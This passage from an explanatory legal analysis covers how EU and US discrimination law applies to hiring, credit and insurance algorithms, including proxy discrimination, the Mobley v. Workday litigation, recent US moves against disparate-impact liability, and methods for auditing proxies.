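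Five years later, in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the Court applied this reasoning to benefits. Arizona let its employees save for retirement through a choice of private insurers. Men and women paid in the same amounts, but every insurer paid women a smaller monthly pension for life. The Court held the state responsible, despite its defense that the insurers had set the rates, because it had chosen the insurers and offered their terms to its employees.

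Kelly-Lyth argues that under EU law, too, an employer should be liable for a hiring model's direct discrimination, whether its own staff built the model or a vendor supplied it.

*Manhart* and *Norris* concern employers, so state law determines whether a US car insurer can charge men more. Many states allow it. In the EU, a 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let member states opt out where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state used the exemption for at least one type of insurance. Belgium allowed pricing by sex for life insurance but not car insurance, while France and Germany allowed it for both.

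Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged the Belgian law. The challenge led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2011 ruling in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, usually known as *Test-Achats*. The Court reasoned that because the directive aimed at equal premiums and benefits, the legislature must have regarded men and women as being in comparable situations when they buy insurance. An exemption with no end date worked against that aim. The Court therefore held the exemption incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, without finding that the insurers' statistics were wrong. The exemption lapsed on 21 December 2012.

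After the ruling, insurers were unsure how they could still use sex and the variables that correlate with it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) was meant to settle this. Insurers may still record customers' sex, use it to estimate their total liabilities, and aim advertising at women or men, but they may not charge two individuals different premiums or give them different benefits "simply because their gender is not the same".

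In life and health insurance, sex may help an insurer interpret other facts about a customer. A family history of breast cancer raises a woman's risk more than a man's, and the same waist-to-hip ratio means something different for each sex, so the insurer needs to know the customer's sex to assess either. A single health-insurance model may therefore use sex to interpret a medical history but not to set the basic price.

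Factors that correlate with sex are lawful if they are "true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's example, a car insurer may charge more for a larger engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it may not base prices on the driver's height or weight. One way to check a factor is to see whether it still predicts claims among men alone and among women alone.

Age is different again because EU law did not regulate its use in insurance, as the Commission noted. Suppose an EU insurer has equal numbers of men and women in each age group, and its average yearly claims per driver are as follows.

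| Driver | Average claims (€) | Lawful price before costs and profit (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Man under 25 | 900 | 750 |
| Woman under 25 | 600 | 750 |
| Man aged 25 or over | 420 | 400 |
| Woman aged 25 or over | 380 | 400 |

The insurer may charge younger drivers €350 more than older ones, unless national law prevents it. It may not pass on the €300 difference in cost between young men and young women, although that difference is nearly as large and comes from the same claims records. Each young woman therefore pays €150 more than the average cost of insuring a young woman, and the insurer can use its records of customers' sex to calculate the average it charges her.

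The Commission defends the distinction between age and sex by saying that a legislature may treat people of different ages as not being in a comparable situation, at least for life insurance. This is unconvincing statistically, since men and women also differ in life expectancy. A better defence is that age-based prices, unlike sex-based prices, even out over a lifetime, because a driver who pays the high rate at 20 will pay the lower one at 40.

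Workplace pensions fall under a separate EU directive, which allows schemes to pay men and women different benefits where actuarial data justify it. In the Commission's view, *Test-Achats* did not affect that rule. The smaller pension that Norris successfully challenged in Arizona could therefore be lawful in an EU workplace scheme.

### When another feature counts as the attribute

An employer can't avoid the ban on sex discrimination by using a criterion that only applies to women. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch youth centre refused to hire its preferred candidate because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her maternity absence. Its reason was financial, and all the other candidates were women too. The Court of Justice still found direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant.

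Courts now describe a feature like pregnancy as "inextricably linked" to the protected attribute, and treat a decision based on the feature as a decision based on the attribute. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, finds three patterns in the Court's cases. In *Dekker*, the feature could affect only members of the protected group. In *Maruko* (2008), a pension scheme paid survivors' benefits only to spouses in a country where same-sex couples could not marry, so the rule excluded every same-sex couple. In more recent cases, the feature has excluded all or a clearly defined part of the protected group, along with some people outside it. In *Hay* (2013), for example, a French employer gave extra leave and a bonus to employees who married. Employees in civil partnerships got neither, including those in heterosexual couples, who could have married.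 The Court still found direct discrimination, because gay couples could not marry.

UK courts apply a narrower test, known as exact correspondence. Everyone who loses out must belong to the protected group, though not every member of the group has to lose out. The Eastleigh pool's pricing met this test because everyone who had to pay because of the unequal pension ages was a man aged 60 to 64. The rule in *Hay* would probably have failed it, since some of the people who were denied the bonus were heterosexual.

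Even the EU cases are hard to reconcile. The Court held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. It also refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

These cases cover features like the invented lender's pension box. If everyone in the older group had pension income and no one else did, deducting points for it would meet even the UK test, and the law would treat the deduction as one for age. But some people draw pensions at 55, so the match is not exact. The Court of Justice was less strict in *Andersen*, where it treated entitlement to an employer's pension as inextricably linked to age. In US credit law, Regulation B directly forbids lenders to discount income because it comes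 from a pension.

First names are a harder case. Parviainen discusses a real hiring model in which an audit found that the name Jared was one of the two strongest signs of good performance. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and five of the men are called Jared. Favouring that name disadvantages all 500 women and the other 495 men. Women make up barely half of the people disadvantaged, so there would be no link to sex under the UK test. Parviainen argues that there is a link, because almost no woman is called Jared and favouring the name therefore excludes virtually all women. But most first names belong almost entirely to one sex, so by this reasoning nearly any weight on any name would count as sex discrimination, even in a model whose weights on men's and women's names cancelled out. The other strong sign was playing lacrosse at high school. Parviainen doubts that this is inextricably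 linked to sex, since some women play and many men do not.

Weerts and colleagues turn the two conditions for a proxy, association and influence, into a legal test. They call association "proxy capacity" and define it as how well a feature, or a set of features, allows someone to infer the protected attribute. For direct discrimination, they think there should be not only a statistical tendency but also a reason to believe that the person would not have the feature but for the attribute, as with pregnancy and sex. They call influence "proxy use" and define it as how far the model's output depends on the feature or set of features.

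Two harmless features can form a proxy together. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls. Having attended the school reveals little about an applicant's sex, and neither does being over a certain age. But if the model gives higher scores to people who attended the school and are old enough to have left before the girls arrived, only men benefit. A model with hundreds of features could contain many such combinations without its builder knowing. Weerts and colleagues think courts would accept simple combinations as proxies, but it is unclear how complicated a combination judges would consider.

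### Do many algorithms discriminate directly?

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth, 2023) challenged European lawyers' long-held assumption that most biased models could give rise only to indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an employer accused of indirect discrimination can defend its model as an accurate way to find good workers, but that defence is generally unavailable for direct discrimination.

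The argument, as Kelly-Lyth summarises it, has two parts. The first concerns traits that are inextricably linked to a protected attribute, such as having attended a girls' school. If a model lowers a candidate's score because of the school's name, deploying it is direct discrimination, just as it would be if a clerk deducted five points by hand. The second part concerns prejudice that a model has learned. A manager who unconsciously favours men already discriminates directly under UK law. If a developer trains a model on that manager's past choices, and the model learns to favour traits that are common among men, Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue that the law should treat the result the same way, even if no single trait is a perfect proxy for sex.

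*CHEZ* (2015) gives some support to the second part. A Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters out of customers' reach in Roma districts, where it alleged that people tampered with them. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if ethnic origin had determined the company's decision, even though the woman who complained was not Roma. The 40-year-old whose score fell because the invented lender's staff had refused older people is in a similar position, though EU law does not cover age in lending.

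The first part of the argument is convincing when the link is as clear as the name of a girls' school. The second part has a problem, which Kelly-Lyth acknowledges. Slow speech and active verbs might be signs of a good salesperson, or they might be what biased recruiters liked, and a model could give them the same weight in either case. Whether the employer had any defence would depend on how the training data came about, which the employer may not know. Weerts and colleagues leave this kind of discrimination out of their test because judges have decided the human cases intuitively, without giving a rule that anyone could apply to a machine.

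Another objection is that the "but for" question would make too many decisions count as direct discrimination. In the UK case of *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman when their relationship ended. She argued that he would not have dismissed her but for her sex, since otherwise there would have been no relationship. She lost, because the breakup was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background. Almost any feature of a person's life depends in some way on their sex or race. If that were enough for direct discrimination, few cases would still count as indirect, and employers would lose the chance to justify even sensible criteria.

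Claimants also have to identify the proxy. Parviainen imagines a hiring system that combines eye movements, background noise, web browser version and the time taken to finish a video interview. No applicant could show that this combination was a proxy for sex or race. Parviainen thinks claims could still succeed if courts looked at the reasons behind the treatment and required employers to explain the treatment once an applicant had shown grounds for suspicion. This would help only if the employer could find out how its own system worked.

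### Which uses the law permits

The table covers only uses of the attribute itself or of features that courts treat as equivalent to it.

| Attribute | Decision | Jurisdiction | May the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Hiring | US and EU | Only if the particular job requires it |
| Race | Hiring | US | No; Title VII has no occupational exception for race |
| Race | Hiring | EU | Only as a genuine occupational requirement |
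| Age | Hiring | US | Not against people aged 40 or over, unless the job requires it |
| Age | Hiring | EU | Yes, where national law permits it and it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim |
| Age | Hiring | UK | Yes, if it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| Sex | Workplace pension | US | No, for either contributions or benefits |
| Sex | Workplace pension | EU | Yes, for benefits in some schemes, if actuarial data justify the difference |
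| Sex | Car insurance price | US | Depends on the state |
| Sex | Car insurance price | EU | No, for contracts made since 21 December 2012 |
| Age | Car insurance price | EU | Yes, unless national law prevents it |
| Age | Credit score | US | Yes, in a statistically sound system, but not against applicants aged 62 or older |
| Sex or race | Credit score | US | No |

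## What the law says when a model uses features that correlate with the attribute

Employment gaps are more common among women than men, mainly because more women take time out to care for children. They are also more common among people who have been seriously ill. But many healthy men have gaps too, so a court is unlikely to treat a gap as equivalent to sex or disability. If a hiring model marks applicants down for a gap, the main legal question is whether the employer has a good enough reason to use a criterion that disadvantages some groups more than others. EU and US law differ over who has to prove what, and since April 2025 the US government has been trying to narrow the US rules on such criteria.

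### The EU test for indirect discrimination

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an accountancy firm whose model rejects anyone who has recently spent more than a year out of work. Three hundred of the women and 100 of the men have such a gap, so the model passes 70 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men.

Under the EU's equality directives, indirect discrimination can arise when "an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A rejected woman would have to show the disadvantage, but not that anyone intended it. EU law sets no fixed threshold for how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that required two years' service before employees could claim unfair dismissal. About 77 per cent of men and 69 per cent of women met the condition in 1985. The Court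 doubted that this difference was large enough, but added that a smaller one could count if it persisted over a long period. The accountants' 20-point difference would be much easier to rely on.

Two cases help a claimant who doesn't know how the model works. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that nobody could tell why women earned less on average, and the Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove the system was not discriminatory. In *Essop* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues, for reasons no one could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test produced the difference, but not why.

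Once the claimant has shown a disadvantage, the employer must show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, and goes no further than necessary. The Court of Justice set out the core of this test in *Bilka* (1986), about a German department store that excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. The store wanted to discourage part-time work because part-timers tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court told the German judges to decide whether the exclusion was an appropriate and necessary way to meet a real business need.

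The accountants might say that they need people who know the current tax rules, which is a legitimate aim. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants without a gap would pass a test on those rules, compared with 70 per cent of applicants with a gap. A gap is then a weak sign of out-of-date knowledge, but perhaps good enough to count as suitable. It is harder to show that using it is necessary. The model rejects 280 people who would have passed the test and lets through 320 who would have failed it. If the firm gave everyone the test instead, 770 women and 790 men would pass, and the difference between the sexes would almost disappear.

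The Court of Justice held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer cannot justify indirect discrimination solely by the cost of avoiding it, so the expense of testing 2,000 people would not be enough on its own. *Cadman* (2006) is more helpful to the firm. It held that employers may normally pay more for longer service without proving that it makes each worker better, unless a worker's evidence raises serious doubts. But the firm's model doesn't measure experience, which weakens any argument that a gap is simply missing experience. The model rejects a woman with fifteen years' practice and a thirteen-month break, and accepts a man who qualified last year.

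Most models would subtract points for a gap rather than reject people outright. The firm would then also have to justify the size of the deduction. A ten-point difference in test results would not justify a penalty that pushed nearly everyone with a gap to the bottom of the list.

### Meta's job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have considered a model that learned its own criteria. Facebook's advertising system predicts which users are likely to respond to an ad and shows it to them. The campaign group Global Witness tested the system by placing job ads without specifying the audience's sex. In the Netherlands, Facebook showed ads for typically female occupations mainly to women. In France, it showed ads for mechanics and pilots mostly to men, and ads for preschool teachers and psychologists mostly to women.

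Global Witness and women's organisations complained in both countries. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated on grounds of sex. It held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and changed it to avoid reinforcing stereotypes. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French authority that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision and was assessing its options. Neither body can force the company to comply.

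Such a system aims to show users ads that interest them and to save advertisers from paying to reach people who would ignore them. That aim is legitimate, and predicting responses serves it. But the predictions reflect a labour market already divided by sex, so a woman who would make a good mechanic may never see the vacancy because other women did not click on similar ads. Meta would also struggle to show that it had no less harmful option, because after a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department it built a system for housing ads that narrows the difference between an ad's target audience and the people who see it. It later extended that system to job ads in the US.

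### The US sequence for disparate impact

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, describes the three-step US test under Title VII in the context of AI hiring. First, the claimant identifies a specific neutral practice that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet its needs with less effect on the group.

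At the first step, US agencies have long used a rule of thumb from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A group's pass rate counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The accountants' ratio is 70 to 90, or 78 per cent, just below the 80 per cent threshold. Title VII also lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if she can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. This could matter a great deal for a model with hundreds of interacting features.

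Title VII does not define business necessity. The phrase comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The legal test for business necessity is therefore whether a practice is sufficiently connected to the work.

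Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers could demonstrate that connection by showing that a test score predicts performance, that the test covers important parts of the job, or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. A hiring model would usually rely on prediction, so label bias is a risk too. If the accounting firm measures performance by the ratings of managers who distrust people with gaps, it could use those managers' prejudice as evidence of business necessity.

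The tax test matters at the third step. In the EU, the employer must show that it had no less harmful way to achieve its aim, whereas in the US the claimant must identify a less harmful way, which is hard for someone who has never seen the model or its data. However, Höltgen and Oliver's tests of deletion suggest that such alternatives may be common.

Age discrimination falls under a separate US statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which gives employers an easier defence. An employer has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, but it doesn't have to prove business necessity.

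### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US test of these rules for hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. According to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday and got none of them, and that some rejections arrived within hours. He and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday denies. They also argue that Mobley's CV could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

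Workday doesn't hire anyone for its customers, so the court first had to decide whether the plaintiff could sue it. Judge Rita Lin held that Workday was not an employment agency but could be the employers' "agent", because the employers had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

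Workday publicly defends its technology by saying that it "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (quoted in Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). This answers a claim of disparate treatment but not a disparate-impact claim, which assumes that the criteria are neutral.

On race, the plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September 2026 to let them sue on behalf of a nationwide class, and Workday opposed this on 10 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the lawsuit combines three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and which each customer configures for itself. In effect, it is arguing that there is no single practice to challenge. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence,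 from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. That is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing whether or not a feature changed who was successful. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and 27 million job offers, or about thirteen applications per offer.

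The age claim is further along. On 16 May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 Lin confirmed that the age statute protects job applicants as well as employees, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the statute, so Workday may well raise the point again on appeal. Workday now wants the court to dissolve the collective, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and its customers handed over do not include it. If that is right, the plaintiffs have a serious problem at the first step of the test, because they cannot compare pass rates without some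 measure of age. They might be able to estimate ages from graduation dates.

In a disability claim, one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can infer poor health from employment gaps and patterns of medical leave. Lin allowed the claim to proceed on 22 June 2026, but the court has not decided whether the theory is legally sound or whether the software penalises gaps. The law firm Duane Morris points out that Workday had argued only that the plaintiff was not permitted to add the theory at that stage. News reports nonetheless treated the decision as an important ruling on proxies.

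Lin will hear arguments from both sides about the race class and the age collective on 9 March 2027. No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact, or whether business necessity would justify it.

### The US government's case against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An order cannot repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce and how they interpret the law.

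The CFPB followed with its rule on credit, in force since 21 July 2026. Its main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against an applicant on certain grounds but contains none of the wording about effects that led the Supreme Court to accept disparate-impact claims under other statutes. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on the Act's legislative history. The best argument against the new rule also comes from that history. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but the lawsuit that two organisations filed in October could eventually bring it before the Court.

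Title VII is harder for the government to reinterpret, because Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional because it pushes employers to make decisions by race. Nearly every hiring criterion affects some group more than another, so employers who want to avoid being sued have a reason to keep adjusting their criteria until they select each group at the same rate. The Office's example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven unlawfully discriminated when it discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better.

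The Office concludes that disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It would therefore change each step of the test. Claimants would have to prove from the start that the practice itself caused the disparity. Background checks, aptitude tests and similar requirements would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. An employer would need to show only that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Every claimant would also have to produce an alternative that was equally effective, including on cost.

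| | EU law | Title VII as enacted | The Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the employer must show | A legitimate aim, and that the criterion is suitable and necessary | That the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity | That the criterion is a rational way to serve a valid purpose |
| Who must deal with alternatives | The employer | The claimant, if the employer has justified the criterion | The claimant, in every case |
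| The accountants' rule on gaps | Probably unlawful, since they could use a test | Unlawful if they cannot justify it, or if they refuse an equally effective test | Probably lawful, since a test costs more |

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal published on 1 July by former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and offers no evidence that the existing test drives employers to decide by race. The *Ricci* majority had already addressed the conflict by requiring an employer to have strong evidence that it would be liable before it takes race into account.

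The critics' reading fits the statute's text better. In 1991 Congress required the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption that it is job-related comes close to reversing that burden. The statute also gives claimants two ways to win, either because the employer fails to justify the practice or because it refuses a good alternative, but the Office requires an alternative in both cases. The Office's constitutional argument is less settled, since the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone could raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court also limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The former EEOC leaders reply that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw electoral districts, which is very different from a hiring test.

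Looking for likely intent is an especially poor way to judge a model. The accountancy firm's model could have learned to penalize gaps from old hiring decisions, even if nobody at the firm wanted to exclude mothers. Burrows (2026), one of the former chairs, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Under the Office's reading, an employer would have little legal reason to find out what those reasons are.

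The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its guidance. On 30 June it rescinded two documents on voluntary affirmative action. In October it voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026: *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had already deleted its guidance on measuring disparate impact in hiring algorithms, which it had cited when it supported Mobley earlier in his case.

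On 8 December the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). The Office had called the validation rules far too burdensome because an employer that relied on prediction had to meet 34 documentation requirements. On the same day, the EEOC voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces (Associated Press, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies*, 2026), which will make disparities harder to find.

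### Claims that remain available

None of these changes repeals Title VII. The Office's opinion does not bind the courts, and people can still bring their own disparate-impact claims, as Mobley has, so employers that stop validating their models because the EEOC has lost interest could still lose in court. The Office left the age statute out of its opinion because, in its view, disparate-impact liability for age does not raise the same constitutional problems. The opinion's argument therefore threatens Mobley's age claim less than his race claim.

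In housing, disparate-impact claims rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which no agency can overturn. A tenant-screening model that penalised gaps in employment could be challenged on this basis. Disparate-impact claims are weaker against programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court ruled out private claims of this kind in 2001, and the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for these programmes in December 2025.

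In her June ruling, Lin held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants who live in other states and want jobs there, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California.

The ban on disparate treatment also remains fully in force, and it covers neutral criteria that someone adopts as a stand-in for a protected attribute. If a partner at the accountancy firm chose the rule on gaps to keep out mothers, the rule would be intentional sex discrimination, and Title VII does not allow business necessity as a defence to that. The Office accepts that statistics can help prove such an intention. It also regards a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if an employer makes it to alter the racial balance of its workforce. A US employer that replaces the rule on gaps with a tax test should therefore record that the test better measures what its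 accountants need to know.

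## Testing whether a feature stands in for the attribute

A penalty for employment gaps and a test of tax knowledge can both give women and men different results. To find out whether either feature works as a proxy for sex, an auditor can measure its proxy capacity (whether the feature reveals sex) and its proxy use (whether the model relies on the feature). These are the two parts of the legal test that Weerts and colleagues proposed. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares definitions from lawyers and computer scientists and centres on the same two elements.

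### Why capacity alone proves little

Almost every fact about a person correlates a little with their sex, age or race, so an auditor who checked only whether a feature can predict the attribute could call nearly every feature a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is associated with race, so the test result helps to predict race. But the allele also causes sickle-cell anaemia, so it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race when a clinic uses it to predict that disease.

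A feature's capacity to stand in for an attribute also depends on which population the auditor measures. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with an attribute worldwide, a strong one in the US, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A vendor that tested its hiring software on worldwide data would miss a proxy that matters to employers in Atlanta. It is therefore sensible to test the feature on the people the model will score.

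*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses invented banks to show why an auditor has to check whether a model uses information about race, as well as whether its data reveal race. The banks' applicants live in four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black, so the postcode reveals a good deal about race. One bank could infer race from its data but doesn't. It lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black postcode because both are suburbs.

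Another bank prefers white areas and hides this by directing its offers in Black areas to people who have little interest in borrowing. Suppose half the people in every area want a loan. If the bank makes offers to the half who want one in white areas and the half who don't in Black areas, 50 per cent of each group gets an offer. Comparing offer rates would not reveal that the bank treats everyone according to an estimate of their race.

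### A narrower definition

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) think that a test that combines capacity and use is still too broad. In the slides *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) sets two conditions for proxy discrimination. Using the neutral feature must disproportionately harm a protected group, and the feature must be useful because it correlates with the protected attribute. For example, a car insurer might find that people who shop at a men's clothing store make more claims. Shopping there predicts claims only because most of the customers are men.

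Weerts and colleagues give an example that this definition excludes. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and makes them less religious. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary will then disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts good work because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this ordinary indirect discrimination.

The narrower definition correctly excludes the sickle-cell test, which predicts the disease without any help from race. It also covers the cases where a defence based on accuracy is most troubling. A feature that is accurate because it correlates with sex can reproduce the outcomes that a ban on using sex was meant to prevent, and the employer or insurer can still truthfully say that the feature works.

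The definition is less useful for features that predict the outcome partly independently of the attribute and partly because of it. The invented lender's pension box is an easy case, since it predicts refusals only because staff refused older people. But the repayment record is a sound reason for a higher score, so the definition would not count it as a proxy, even though deleting age distorted its weight. An auditor therefore needs to measure how much of a feature's weight comes from the attribute.

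### Getting data on the attribute

Even when a model doesn't use the attribute as an input, an auditor needs to know each person's attribute to test the model. Organisations often lack this information. This problem has arisen over age in the lawsuit against Workday. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, note that US credit law originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to prevent deliberate discrimination. France and many other European countries collect no racial statistics. When people can choose whether to disclose an attribute such as sexual orientation, those who do may differ from those who don't.

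The best way to obtain the protected attribute is to ask people or link the model's data to records in which they have described themselves. The Federal Reserve linked credit records to Social Security data. Where neither is possible, auditors often infer the attribute. The usual US method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines Census data on surnames and places of residence. The CFPB used inferred race in 2013 to detect racial disparities in car loans, and companies and politicians who wanted to limit its powers attacked the method as statistically invalid.

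Many transgender scholars and other critics also argue that inferring gender is morally wrong, because it misgenders people and because even a correct guess treats gender as something outsiders can read from a face or a name. Dong and Wang accept these arguments and conclude that no prediction of gender is legitimate. But they distinguish legitimacy from validity, which here means whether the measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. They argue that inferred gender can validly measure discrimination against women as a group, but not against transgender and nonbinary people. An auditor should infer gender only to describe groups, and only if the audit provides a benefit that no other reasonable method could.

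They also advise auditors to infer only what the decision-maker could have perceived. A recruiter who reads CVs reacts to the gender that a name suggests, so a survey of recruiters about names is better training data than a register of births. This seems right for human recruiters but less clearly right for a model, which can pick up correlates of sex that no recruiter would notice.

Errors in the inferred attribute also affect the results. Suppose a model scores men 20 points higher than women on average, the two groups are equally large, and the auditor mislabels one in ten people of each sex. If those errors are unrelated to the scores, the measured gap is only 16 points, because each labelled group contains 10 per cent of the other sex. An auditor who infers sex from first names also cannot use the result to test whether first names are a proxy for sex, because the names would predict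 the inferred sex perfectly even if they predicted actual sex poorly.

EU data-protection law restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must protect the data, limit and document access to them, and keep them from other parties. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

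The exception does not cover car insurance pricing, because that is not on the Act's high-risk list, but an insurer would not need it to test whether a feature stands in for sex or age. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, so anyone relying on it should check the Act's current wording.

### Measuring capacity

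An auditor who has data on the protected attribute can measure how closely each feature tracks it. Weerts and colleagues do this with the Adult dataset, which contains US Census records for 48,842 people and is a common benchmark for predicting who earns more than $50,000. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. On their scale, 0 means the variables are independent and 1 means they are interchangeable. The strongest candidate proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the householder, which scored only 0.271.

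That figure is modest even though two of the feature's values identify sex almost perfectly. Of the people recorded as husbands, 19,715 were men and one was a woman. Of those recorded as wives, 2,328 were women and three were men. The average is low because other values are much less informative. For example, the people living outside a family included 5,870 women and 6,713 men. An auditor should therefore check the counts for each value of a feature as well as the overall figure.

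Small counts and large numbers of tests can also mislead. Everyone born in Laos was in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, but there were only 23 of them. An auditor who checks every pair of 100 features for a link to sex will run 4,950 tests. Even if no pair has a real link, about 250 will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Checking the strongest results on a second sample removes most of these false alarms.

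To measure how well many features together stand in for the attribute, the auditor can train a second model to predict the attribute from them. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model as the one under audit, so that it can find the same kinds of pattern. A neural network might be able to predict sex from the features even if a simple linear model cannot.

### Measuring use

The basic test of whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature, keep everything else the same and see whether the score changes. Anyone who can submit cases to the model can do this. For example, an auditor could remove the word "women's" from a CV and score the CV again. Photographs are much harder to test, because nobody can change the pixels that indicate skin colour without changing other things. Tschantz adds that some types of model use every available feature a little, so auditors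 should start with the features that have the largest effects.

Datta and colleagues look inside the model instead. Their method divides a model into the intermediate calculations that lead to its output, such as one branch of a decision tree, and tests each calculation for both capacity and use. They measure capacity as

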